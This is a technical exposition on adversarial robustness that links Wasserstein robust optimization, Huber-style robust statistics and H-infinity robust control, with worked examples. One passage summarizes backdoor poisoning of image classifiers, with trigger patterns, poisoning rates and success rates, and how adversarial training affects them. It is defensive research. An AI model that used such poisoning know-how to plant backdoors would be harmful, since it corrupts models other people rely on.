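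Let $P$ be the data distribution and $Q$ any distribution within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of it, with labels unchanged. Some transport plan then pairs each input $x$ from $P$ with an input $x'$ from $Q$ that is at most $\varepsilon$ away. The loss at $x'$ cannot exceed the largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Averaging over the plan gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[L(\theta,x',y)\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

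For the converse, move every input to the worst point within its reach. No input has moved farther than $\varepsilon$, so the new distribution lies in the ball, and its average loss equals the right-hand side. Hence

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The converse assumes that every input has a worst point and that these points can be chosen measurably. Pydi and Jog prove both if the loss takes the higher value wherever it jumps. They also show that in Euclidean space the equality holds for any Lebesgue measurable loss if the maximum over $\delta$ is read as a supremum, though there may then be no worst distribution. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values,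 and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) credits the result to Staib and Jegelka and to Zhu and colleagues.

This result brings adversarial training closer to Wald's criterion, which has the maximum outside the average, as the left-hand side now does. Adversarial training is therefore a minimax rule in which Nature may choose any distribution in a small ball around the data. However, the ball excludes distributions in which one class becomes more common, or in which fog changes some images by more than $\varepsilon$.

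A ball of finite order with the same radius is larger, because an average distance never exceeds the maximum. Robustness over it is therefore a stricter requirement, and it implies robustness to perturbations of size $\varepsilon$.

### A price instead of a budget

The equivalence does not make the inner maximization any easier for a deep network. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, changed the problem so that an exact solution is sometimes possible. Their adversary has no fixed budget but pays a price $\gamma$ per unit of transport cost $c$. Robust control uses a similar penalty in H-infinity games. Each training example $z_0$ then contributes

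$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\left[\ell(\theta,z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\right]$$

Suppose the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss can then curve upwards at a rate of at most $L$, while the penalty curves downwards at rate $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ exceeds $L$, the expression in brackets is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches quickly.

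The price also yields a certificate. For any distribution $Q$ whose transport cost from $P$ is at most $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(\theta,Z)\right]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\left[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)\right]$$

because the adversary pays at most $\gamma\rho$ in total and gains at most $\phi_\gamma$ on each example after paying. For instance, suppose that moving a single input by $\delta$ changes its loss from 0 to $\delta+\delta^2$, so $L=2$. At $\gamma=4$, the adversary maximizes $\delta-\delta^2$ and moves the input by $\tfrac12$, at a transport cost of $\tfrac18$. The ceiling for that cost is $4\times\tfrac18+\tfrac14=0.75$, exactly the loss at $\delta=\tfrac12$. For a cost of $\tfrac12$, the same price still gives a valid ceiling, 2.25, but the true worst case is 2. At $\gamma=1$ the adversary's gain has no limit and the ceiling is infinite.

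Large budgets correspond to small values of the penalty $\gamma$. For a deep network, $\gamma$ may then fall below $L$, and gradient steps can miss the worst perturbation. Sinha and colleagues say that their method then becomes a heuristic like any other. The method also requires smooth hidden units, because with ReLU units the gradient is discontinuous and computing $\phi_\gamma$ is NP-hard.

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a small convolutional network with smooth units. With the penalty they chose, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They compared the network with three others, trained on one-step or repeated gradient attacks of matching size. All four had at least 99% accuracy on clean images. Under projected gradient attacks, the penalized network was the most robust to small perturbations but less robust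 than the others to large ones. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

The certificate bounds the average loss and does not show that any particular image is safe. To cover new data, it needs an additional error term, which Sinha and colleagues left out of their plots and thought might be too large for security-critical use. The attacks in these experiments took only 15 steps, which is few by later standards.

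### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the penalized version. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it a common practical variant and notes that the inner problem is typically nonconvex for modern models. It tests two new methods on CIFAR-10 and on control tasks with uncertain physical parameters, but does not try to compete with the best robust training pipelines. The radius also still has to be chosen carefully. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves guarantees against sampling error and attacks together, but warns that too large a training budget may hurt performance on clean data.

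Networks trained against attacks with a fixed limit on the change to each image can fail badly when the limit applies only on average. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) attacked a CIFAR-100 network with a clean accuracy of 73.9%. With a limit of 8/255 on every image, its accuracy was about 39%. With the same radius in the order-2 Wasserstein distance, it fell below 15%, and in the order-1 distance below 2%. Under an average limit, an attacker can leave the hard-to-flip images unchanged and make larger changes to those that need slightly more than 8/255. Whether this matters in practice depends on whether a real attacker can change some images more by changing others less. If the limit is meant to keep changes invisible, it applies to each image separately.

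Other work combines the two kinds of adversary. Attacks on language models often perturb the vectors that represent words, and training against them usually averages the resulting losses with equal weights. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a divergence set, so that one adversary perturbs each example and another gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. This addresses a weakness of the worst-case training objective. In the earlier example of 100 images, the network that failed badly on one image had an average loss of 0.1, so the objective ranked it above the network with a loss of 0.2 on every image. With the divergence set from the delivery example, the first network's loss rises to 0.54 while the second's stays at 0.2, so the ranking reverses.

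*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies models that learn a task from examples in their input, and places a Wasserstein ball around a distribution of tasks rather than a distribution of inputs.

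## Corrupted training data versus perturbed test inputs

Huber's estimator and an adversarially trained network are both called "robust", but they protect against different problems, and neither protection implies the other. Huber's estimator is meant to recover the underlying parameter from data that are already corrupted. Adversarial training assumes the training data are sound and prepares the network for inputs that an attacker perturbs after training.

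### Four differences

| | Huber's contamination model | Worst-case training objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the adversary acts | before the learner fits anything | after the learner has fixed the model |
| Share of points touched | a limited fraction | possibly all |
| How far they move | any distance | at most the radius of the norm ball |
| What counts as success | an estimate close to the truth about clean data | a right prediction on the altered input |

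A classifier might answer "yes" for any input above the midpoint between the medians of two classes. Using medians keeps that midpoint near its correct value, say 0, even if some of the training data are wildly wrong. But an attacker who can move a test input by 0.5 can still push an input at 0.3 across the boundary.

The four features can also vary separately. Rounding errors, for instance, touch every training point before the fit but move each one only slightly.

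An adversary who corrupts training data can sometimes do more harm by seeing the sample first. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares an adversary who inspects the sample before corrupting it with one who has to commit in advance. Estimating the mean of a normal distribution takes about the same amount of data against either. But when 1% of the data is corrupted and the dimension is very high, testing whether the mean is zero takes about 100 times as much data against the adversary who sees the sample, ignoring logarithmic factors. Canonne and colleagues point out that keeping training data secret might therefore be a partial defence against poisoning, but they also give evidence that the advantage of secrecy disappears for any test fast enough to run.

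### One hundred readings

Suppose we have 100 readings from a standard normal distribution, whose true centre is 0, and someone replaces ten of them with 1000. The mean jumps to about 100. The median moves to about 0.14, because 50 of the 90 good readings must lie below it. The ten bad values are also easy to spot, and deleting them leaves enough good readings for a good estimate.

Now suppose someone instead adds 0.5 to every reading. The mean and the median both move by 0.5, and no estimator can detect the change, because the shifted readings have the same distribution as untouched readings with a true centre of 0.5. If the shift can be up or down, readings centred on 0.5 might come from a true centre of 0 or of 1. Any estimate is then wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, however many readings there are.

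### Correcting the data or hedging against a change

Blanchet and colleagues trace the difference to the order of events. They distinguish the distribution that the statistician cares about, the one that produced the data, and the one that the decision will face. If the last of these may change after the decision, the statistician has to hedge, which gives the min-max problem of the previous section. If the data were bad before the decision, the adversary has already moved. The statistician can then look for a plausible clean version of the data and fit to that:

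$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta,Z)\right]$$

The set $\mathcal R$ contains the distributions that the data might have had before contamination. This is a min-min problem, and it is optimistic because it is solved with the distribution in $\mathcal R$ that makes the loss smallest.

The two approaches can give very different answers with the same set. For the earlier readings of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 1000, one possible set contains the five distributions that each drop one reading and weight the other four equally. With squared error as the loss, the min-min solution drops the 1000 and estimates 10. In the min-max problem, the adversary drops the 11, and the estimate is 257.25, even higher than the plain mean of 208. If the 1000 is a typing error, 10 is the sensible answer. But if the readings are the costs of five repairs and expensive ones may become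 more common, a planner has reason to prefer 257.25.

The median is also a min-min solution, by a result of Jiang and Xie that Blanchet and colleagues report. Give reading $x_i$ a weight $\omega_i$, let the weights vary subject to $\sum_i 1/\omega_i=n^2$, and minimize $\sum_i\omega_i(\theta-x_i)^2$ over both the weights and $\theta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\Big(\sum_i|\theta-x_i|\Big)^2\;\le\;\Big(\sum_i\omega_i(\theta-x_i)^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i\frac1{\omega_i}\Big)$$

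and weights proportional to $1/|\theta-x_i|$ give equality. The best weights therefore reduce the objective to $\left(\frac1n\sum_i|\theta-x_i|\right)^2$, which the median minimizes. Distant readings get little weight, so the optimism consists in assuming that they are probably wrong. (These weights need not add up to 1, so this is a slight extension of the min-min problem above.)

### Huber's estimator fits both descriptions

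Huber's own theorem addresses a min-max problem rather than a min-min one. He chose the function $\psi$ to minimize the largest variance that any symmetric contamination can cause. Blanchet and colleagues describe his criterion as min-max, and the general standards they list for robust estimators also consider the worst case over contaminations.

The argument from the order of play is also weaker than it seems. Moving second helps a player who has seen the other's move, but the statistician sees only a sample and doesn't know which part of it is corrupted. In Huber's game, the order makes no difference because there is a saddle point.

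The argument holds up better as a description of how the statistician calculates the estimate once the data are in. Huber's loss function satisfies

$$\rho(t)=\min_s\left[\tfrac12(t-s)^2+k|s|\right]$$

where $s$ is a correction to the reading, at a price of $k$ per unit. The best correction is zero if $|t|\le k$, and otherwise it pulls the reading back to a distance of $k$ from the estimate. Minimizing the total loss thus means choosing the estimate and the corrections together, which is min-min. For the five readings and $k=1.398$, the estimate of 10.35 is exactly the mean of 9, 10, 10, 11 and a corrected reading of 11.75.

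So the same estimator is min-max as a rule chosen before the data are seen and min-min as a calculation on the data. The two descriptions are compatible, and Blanchet and colleagues cite a theorem in which a min-min estimator has the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor.

The penalized adversary of Sinha and colleagues does the opposite of Huber's correction, since it moves each data point to raise the loss rather than lower it, with a penalty for moving it. Adversarial training does little about outliers, as the five readings show. If an adversary can move each reading by up to 0.5, the worst-case squared error is $(|x_i-\theta|+0.5)^2$. Minimizing the sum gives an estimate of 207.7, almost the same as the mean, because the pull of a reading still grows with its distance from the estimate and the 1000 still dominates.

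### When every reading moves a little

Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, studied how well robust estimators resist small changes to all the data. Their attacker sees the whole dataset and can move every point, subject to a budget that limits the average size of the changes. They measure an estimator's sensitivity by how far the estimate can move per unit of budget, for very small budgets. The table applies their formulas to the 100 normal readings, with the budget limiting the root mean square of the changes.

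| Estimator | Ten readings become 1000 | Every reading rises by 0.5 | Sensitivity to small changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Huber, $k=1.398$ | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1.09 |
| Mean without the top and bottom 10% | 0.21 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.5 | 7.1 |

The mean is the least robust estimator in the first column and the most robust in the last. Its sensitivity of 1 is the lowest possible for any estimator that shifts along with the data, because an attacker can move all the points together. The median is more sensitive because it depends only on the two middle readings, so the attacker can use the whole budget on those. Its sensitivity of 7.1 applies only to tiny budgets, but it remains more sensitive than the mean at larger ones. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the mean by 0.1, but can move the median by about 0.42 by raising the 16 or so readings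 just above the centre.

Lai and Bayraktar find a trade-off between resisting outliers and resisting small changes, and they derive the estimator that is least sensitive to small changes for a given limit on the influence of outliers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2019) extends the trade-off to problems with several unknowns, such as estimating a centre and a spread together.

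The trade-off depends on the budget being an average. If the attacker can instead move each reading by at most 0.1, every estimate in the table moves by at most 0.1. None of the estimates falls when a reading rises, so the worst attack is to raise all the readings by 0.1. Adversarial training normally limits each input's change separately, so the median's weakness under an average budget is not evidence that outlier-resistant methods are fragile in that setting.

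For average budgets, the sample mean has the smallest worst-case squared error at every size of shift, provided the data have a known limit on their variance. Chao and Dobriban (2023) prove this in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift* for data within a Wasserstein distance (of order 2) of the truth. One of their motivating cases is a set of tissue images from several hospitals, whose equipment makes every image slightly different.

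Suppose the sample mean is computed from 100 readings of variance 1, and an adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.5. If the adversary must move all readings by the same fixed amount, the worst-case squared error is $0.5^2+0.01=0.26$, compared with 0.01 for clean data. If the adversary sees the whole sample first, it can shift every reading in the direction in which the sample mean is already wrong, and the error becomes $(0.5+0.1)^2=0.36$. More data reduces the sampling error of 0.1 but not the 0.5 caused by the shift.

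As Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) note in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, an average shift of 0.5 can move the mean by at most 0.5, so estimating the mean needs no special method. Other quantities can change much more. If the same average shift comes from moving one reading in 100 from 0 to 50, the average square of the readings rises from about 1 to 26. For such quantities and for regression, Zhu and colleagues first replace the data with the closest distribution from a well-behaved family, then calculate the answer from that distribution. This corrects the data before using them, much as Huber's estimator does, but it handles small shifts as well as outliers.

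### Adversarially trained networks and poisoned data

For neural networks, researchers have mostly tested the distinction with backdoor attacks. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and often mislabels them. The trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears on a test image, and then gives the label the attacker wants. Such an attack both corrupts the training data and alters the test input.

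Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. One trigger was a 3×3-pixel checkerboard added to 0.5% of the training images. Another was a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole of each poisoned image, with 5% of the training images poisoned. For adversarial training, they tried both the usual max-norm perturbations and spatial ones, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

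| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Success of the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkerboard | ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | max norm, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | max norm, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Adversarial training can thus remove a backdoor or leave it intact, depending on whether the perturbations disturb the trigger. A checkerboard can change its nine pixels by far more than 12/255, so small changes in brightness do not hide it, while moving the pixels around breaks it up. This can't be the whole explanation, because max-norm training at 16/255 nearly eliminated the checkerboard backdoor, though it also lowered clean accuracy to about 70%.

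In the networks trained with max-norm perturbations, the checkerboard attack succeeded more often as the radius increased to 12/255. Weng and colleagues had earlier concluded that such training can make networks more vulnerable to backdoors, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that several studies have generally observed this. Gao and colleagues consider the conclusion incomplete because it does not account for larger radii.

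The search for the worst perturbation seems to matter. Random spatial distortions that reduced clean accuracy by about as much left the checkerboard backdoor with a 45% success rate. Training against max-norm and spatial perturbations together reduced the average success rate of seven backdoors from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. A rival method that repairs the network after training achieved an average success rate of 7.8% with a clean accuracy of 88.2%, but it needs clean data.

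Results on handwritten digits are more favourable. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a backdoor with an "X" as its trigger always succeeded against ordinary training, even at the lowest poisoning level of 5%, but succeeded at most 5% of the time against adversarial training. This may be partly because the usual radius for digits is much larger, at least 0.1 of the full pixel range. The error under attack on the training set also rose from 9% to 41% as the share of poisoned images grew, so a developer would see that something was wrong with the data.

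Some poisoning attacks use no trigger, and standard adversarial training isn't designed to defend against poisoning of any kind. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) modifies the training procedure to target poisoned data directly, and reports successful defences against various poisoning attacks on image classifiers.

### Where the two theories share a theorem

Despite these differences, Pydi and Jog showed that Huber and Strassen's theory of robust tests also covers perturbed inputs. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the inputs, and let $A^\varepsilon$ be the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of some region $A$. An attacker can move an input into $A$ exactly when it starts in $A^\varepsilon$, so the highest probability that the attacker can give to $A$ is

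$$w(A)=\mu(A^\varepsilon)$$

Huber and Strassen's key condition on $w$ then follows from two facts about distances. A point is within $\varepsilon$ of $A\cup B$ exactly when it is within $\varepsilon$ of $A$ or of $B$. And a point within $\varepsilon$ of $A\cap B$ is within $\varepsilon$ of both. Therefore

$$w(A\cup B)+w(A\cap B)\;\le\;\mu(A^\varepsilon\cup B^\varepsilon)+\mu(A^\varepsilon\cap B^\varepsilon)\;=\;\mu(A^\varepsilon)+\mu(B^\varepsilon)\;=\;w(A)+w(B)$$

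For example, an attacker with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can move an input at 0 to −0.4 or to 0.4, but not to both. The cheat with the die faced the same restriction. Pydi and Jog also show that the technical conditions hold in Euclidean space, so $w$ is a 2-alternating capacity there. They use this in their proof that their classification game has an equilibrium.

Both theories therefore reduce a robust test to an ordinary likelihood ratio test between two least favourable distributions, but the distributions differ. In the earlier example with nine readings of 1 and one of −10, Huber's clipped test favoured $P_1$ (mean 1) over $P_0$ (mean −1) by nearly 4 million to one. If the adversary can instead move each reading by up to 0.5, the least favourable means are −0.5 and 0.5, and the likelihood ratio of a reading $x$ becomes $e^x$ instead of $e^{2x}$. The ten readings then give $e^{9-10}$, which favours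 $P_0$ by 2.7 to one. This test halves each reading's log-likelihood ratio but never clips it, so a single outlier can still decide the result.

### Both kinds of corruption at once

Real datasets can contain a few absurd values as well as small errors everywhere. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, let the adversary replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sample with anything and move the rest by an average of at most $\rho$. They want to recover the whole distribution of the clean data, and they measure the error on projections of the data to $k$ dimensions. If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, their algorithm's error is of order

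$$\sqrt{\varepsilon k}+\rho+\text{sampling error}$$

The first two terms are the best possible, up to constants. Mean estimation is essentially the case $k=1$, so 1% outliers and an average shift of 0.1 contribute about equally to the error.

Either kind of corruption is easier to handle alone. The standard filter, which removes points along directions of high variance, is enough if there are only outliers, and no method improves on using the data unchanged if there are only small shifts. When both occur, high variance is a less reliable sign of outliers, because shifts that are small on average can also raise it, as the reading that moved from 0 to 50 did. The algorithm of Nietert and colleagues therefore allows for some excess variance and filters in several directions at once.

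They then use the cleaned distribution as the centre of a Wasserstein ball and minimize the worst-case loss over that ball. The procedure combines an optimistic step, which corrects the data, with a pessimistic step, which hedges against the remaining error. The resulting decision has an expected loss on clean data close to the best achievable, provided the loss doesn't change too quickly with the data.

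The guarantee is most useful when the loss depends on only a few linear combinations of the inputs, as in a regression with one or two outputs. If the loss depends on $k$ combinations and $k$ is above 2, the sampling error with $n$ training examples contains the factor $n^{-1/k}$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a loss that depends on all 3,072 pixel values, that factor is 0.996, so additional images would hardly reduce the error.

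## Gain: the small-gain theorem, the H-infinity norm and Lipschitz bounds

In robust control, the adversary is whatever the engineer's model of a machine leaves out, and feedback can amplify its effects. A controller measures what the machine does, compares this with what it should do, and acts on the difference. The action changes the next measurement, which changes the next action. This feedback loop lets a thermostat hold a room at 20 °C without measuring the outdoor temperature. It can also make a small disturbance grow, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

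### Optimal controllers for the wrong model

In the early 1970s, the leading design theory was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It assumes that the machine obeys known linear equations and that random noise with known statistics disturbs it. The goal is to minimize an average of squared errors and squared control effort. An LQG controller estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements and multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers. If the model is right, no other controller achieves a lower average.

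*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes the trouble engineers had when they tried the theory on realistic problems. In simulations of moderately rough seas, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft reported "certain theoretical weaknesses" and recommended adjusting the design by common sense. Safonov and Fan blame neglect of stability margins, which measure how far a machine can depart from its model before the loop becomes unstable.

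In 1975, P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, proved that if the controller can measure the whole state exactly, the optimal loop stays stable when every control channel is weakened by up to half or strengthened by any amount. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose whole abstract reads "There are none," showed that no such guarantee holds when the controller has to estimate the state.

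Doyle's counterexample has one control input, one measurement and two state variables. The design depends on a weight $q$ on errors and a noise strength $\sigma$, through $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If the real actuator is $m$ times as strong as the model assumes, the loop can be stable only if

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df}$$

For $q=\sigma=60$, both $d$ and $f$ equal 10, and an actuator that is 1% too strong or 8% too weak makes the loop unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ make the upper margin as small as we like. Smaller values barely help, since the loop tolerates less than 6.25% extra strength however small they are.

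The example doesn't show that every LQG design is fragile, and Doyle advised checking the margins of each one. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) later called the idea of guaranteed margins "a bit silly" and said that even the guarantees that hold when every state is measured had no practical value.

### The small-gain theorem

A tool for checking stability under an imperfect model already existed. The size of a signal $u$ is the square root of its energy, $\lVert u\rVert=\sqrt{\int u(t)^2\,dt}$, and the gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved that if the gain around a loop is below one, bounded inputs produce bounded outputs.

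The proof takes only a few lines. Let a machine $G$ have gain $g$, let a second system $\Delta$ with gain $h$ feed its output back, and let $r$ be an outside signal. The signal entering the machine is $e=r+\Delta(G(e))$, so

$$\lVert e\rVert\;\le\;\lVert r\rVert+gh\,\lVert e\rVert,\qquad\text{and if } gh<1,\qquad \lVert e\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{1-gh}$$

The second step subtracts $gh\lVert e\rVert$ from both sides, which is valid only if $\lVert e\rVert$ is finite. To avoid assuming what we want to prove, we cut all signals off at some time $T$, apply the argument to the part before $T$, and let $T$ grow, which leaves the bound unchanged. This works because neither system responds to future inputs.

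The small-gain theorem does not require linear equations, or any equations. Zames suggested in 1966 that "only coarse information about a system" might be enough for useful conclusions about its behaviour. In 1975, according to Safonov and Fan, control theorists still regarded the theorem as "an exotic plaything".

The system $G(s)=1/(s+1)$ has input $u$ and output $y$, related by $dy/dt=-y+u$. The output slowly follows the input, as the temperature of a room follows the temperature outside. The system multiplies the amplitude of a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ by $1/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$. This factor is largest for a constant input, where it equals 1, so the gain is 1.

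Now feed back $k$ times the output, so that $u=r+ky$ and

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=-(1-k)\,y+r$$

With $k=0.9$ and a constant $r=1$, the output settles at 10, which is the amplification $1/(1-0.9)$ from the theorem. With $k=1$, the output rises forever, so the theorem's limit is exact for constant positive feedback.

With $k=-100$ the loop is also stable, and it responds faster than before, but the theorem doesn't guarantee stability because it uses only the size of the gain, not its sign. A delay in the feedback path doesn't change the gain, so any guarantee based on gain size alone must also hold with a delay. If time is in seconds, a delay of just 0.016 seconds destabilizes this loop, while no delay can destabilize the loop with $k=-0.9$.

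So the theorem can be far too conservative for one known device but exact for a class of unknown ones. If $G$ and $\Delta$ are linear and all we know about $\Delta$ is that its gain is at most $h$, then $gh<1$ is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee stability. Doyle credits robust control with adding this emphasis on necessity to the small-gain methods of the 1960s.

### The H-infinity norm

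For a stable linear system whose behaviour doesn't change over time, the gain is the highest point of the frequency response:

$$\lVert G\rVert_\infty=\sup_\omega|G(j\omega)|$$

This is the H-infinity norm, named after a space of functions that the mathematician G. H. Hardy studied. To see why it equals the energy gain, split the input into frequencies, $\hat u(j\omega)$. Parseval's theorem says that the energies of the parts add up to the energy of the whole, so

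$$\lVert y\rVert^2=\frac1{2\pi}\int|G(j\omega)|^2\,|\hat u(j\omega)|^2\,d\omega\;\le\;\lVert G\rVert_\infty^2\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

We can get as close to equality as we like by concentrating the input's energy near the peak of $|G(j\omega)|$. If there are several inputs and outputs, $G(j\omega)$ is a matrix, and we replace $|G(j\omega)|$ with the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

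LQG instead minimizes the H2 norm, which measures the output when the input is white noise, with its power spread evenly over all frequencies. The resonant system $0.1/(s^2+0.02s+1)$ has an H2 norm of 0.5 but an H-infinity norm of 5, because an adversary can put all the input's energy at the resonant frequency.

The norms also behave differently when systems are connected in a chain. If the output of this resonant system feeds into an identical one, the pair has an H2 norm of 1.77, seven times the product of the separate H2 norms. The H-infinity norm of a chain never exceeds the product of the separate H-infinity norms, and here it equals that product, 25.

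A major reason Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, wanted to replace the quadratic norm was that the quadratic norm of a product can exceed the product of the norms. The effects of model errors travel through products of systems, so they are hard to track with such a norm. Zames also wanted to handle disturbances known only to belong to a set, such as narrow-band audio signals anywhere between 20 and 20,000 Hz. Minimizing a worst-case gain is a minimax method, and Zames conceded that such methods do not necessarily represent uncertainty more faithfully than quadratic ones, but the worst-case gain was easier to work with algebraically.

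Zames posed the problem of choosing the feedback that minimizes the peak of the sensitivity, the fraction of a disturbance that remains after the controller has acted. The peak needs a weight that depends on frequency, because physical machines stop responding at high frequencies. No controller can remove a disturbance there, so the unweighted peak is never below 1.

The H-infinity norm also measures tolerance to model error. Suppose the true machine differs from the model by a relative error of at most $|W(j\omega)|$ at each frequency. Kwakernaak (1993) shows in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* that the loop is stable for every such machine exactly when $\lVert WT\rVert_\infty<1$, where $T$ is the closed loop's response to its commands. For example, if $T(s)=4/(s+4)$, the error can be almost 100% of the model's response at low frequencies and about ten times that response at $\omega=40$.

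Kwakernaak warns against optimizing this tolerance alone. If the machine is stable by itself, the most robust controller is one that does nothing, since it cannot destabilize anything. Similarly, a classifier that gives every input the same label is robust but useless.

### A game with a price on disturbances

*State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1989) gave a practical way to design such controllers and interpreted the design as a game in which one player chooses the disturbance $w$ to make the output large and the other chooses the control $u$ to keep it small.

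A one-variable case shows how it works. Let $dx/dt=u+w$, where $x$ is the machine's error and the controller can see it. The designer wants the energy of the error and the control together to be at most $\gamma^2$ times the energy of the disturbance. The payoff is therefore

$$\int\left(x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2\right)dt$$

and the disturbance pays a price of $\gamma^2$ per unit of energy. Set $X=\gamma/\sqrt{\gamma^2-1}$, which requires $\gamma>1$. If $x$ starts and ends at zero, then the integral of the derivative of $Xx^2$ is zero. Adding it to the payoff and completing the squares gives

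$$\int\left(x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2\right)dt=\int\left[(u+Xx)^2-\gamma^2\left(w-\frac{Xx}{\gamma^2}\right)^2\right]dt$$

The control $u=-Xx$ removes the first square, and what remains can't be positive, so the designer's requirement holds for every disturbance. The worst-case disturbance is $w=Xx/\gamma^2$. These two strategies form a saddle point.

For $\gamma=1.25$, the rule is $u=-1.67x$. As $\gamma$ grows, $X$ approaches 1 and the rule approaches $u=-x$, which is optimal for white noise. The rule for $\gamma=1.25$ has an energy gain of 1.17, compared with 1.41 for $u=-x$, but its average cost under white noise is 13% higher. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the required control grows without bound.

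In the general problem, matrices replace $X$. Doyle and colleagues solve one matrix equation for the control and another for estimating the state from measurements. A stabilizing controller that keeps the norm below $\gamma$ exists exactly when both equations have suitable solutions and the largest eigenvalue of the solutions' product is less than $\gamma^2$. Designers can lower $\gamma$ until one of these conditions fails. As in the small example, the controller approaches the LQG controller as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

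Safonov and Fan trace the game itself back to a 1967 paper by J. Medanic and a 1977 paper by Mageirou and Ho, whose results others rediscovered ten years later. The weight $\gamma^2$ is also the precursor of the penalty that Sinha and colleagues imposed on their adversary for changing training images.

Wind and waves are not chosen to excite a machine's resonance. Doyle wrote in 1996 that designing for the worst disturbance "would seem misguided" if it had not allowed engineers to treat noise and model error together: "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." By then, researchers had found ways to combine white noise with worst-case model errors, so the compromise was less necessary.

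### From loops to layers

Gain compares the size of an output with the size of its input, but a classifier's defender needs to know how much the output changes when the input does. The function $x\sin x$ has a gain of 1, because it is never larger than $x$ in absolute value, yet its slope is unbounded. The defender therefore needs the incremental gain, which is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused it. This is the Lipschitz constant, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a worst-case gain. In 1966 Zames also proved a version of the small-gain theorem for continuity, which concerns such changes.

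A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer's change in output is the next layer's change in input. The constants therefore multiply:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F)\;\le\;\mathrm{Lip}(f_1)\times\mathrm{Lip}(f_2)\times\cdots\times\mathrm{Lip}(f_K)$$

Under the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. For ReLU it is 1. Brau and colleagues report that Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", computed Lipschitz bounds for image classifiers and found them particularly large.

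A known constant gives a certificate. Suppose the network computes a score for each class, with $F_y$ the highest, and its Lipschitz constant is at most $L$ in the Euclidean norm. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the list of scores by a vector of length at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. The gap between two scores is the inner product of the list with a vector whose only nonzero entries are 1 and −1. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap shrinks by at most $\sqrt2L\lVert\delta\rVert$. No perturbation smaller than

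$$\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the answer. If the scores are 2.4, 1.0 and 0.3 and $L=1$, the certified radius is $1.4/\sqrt2\approx0.99$. Computing it takes one pass through the network and no search for attacks. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a confidently wrong prediction gets a large radius too.

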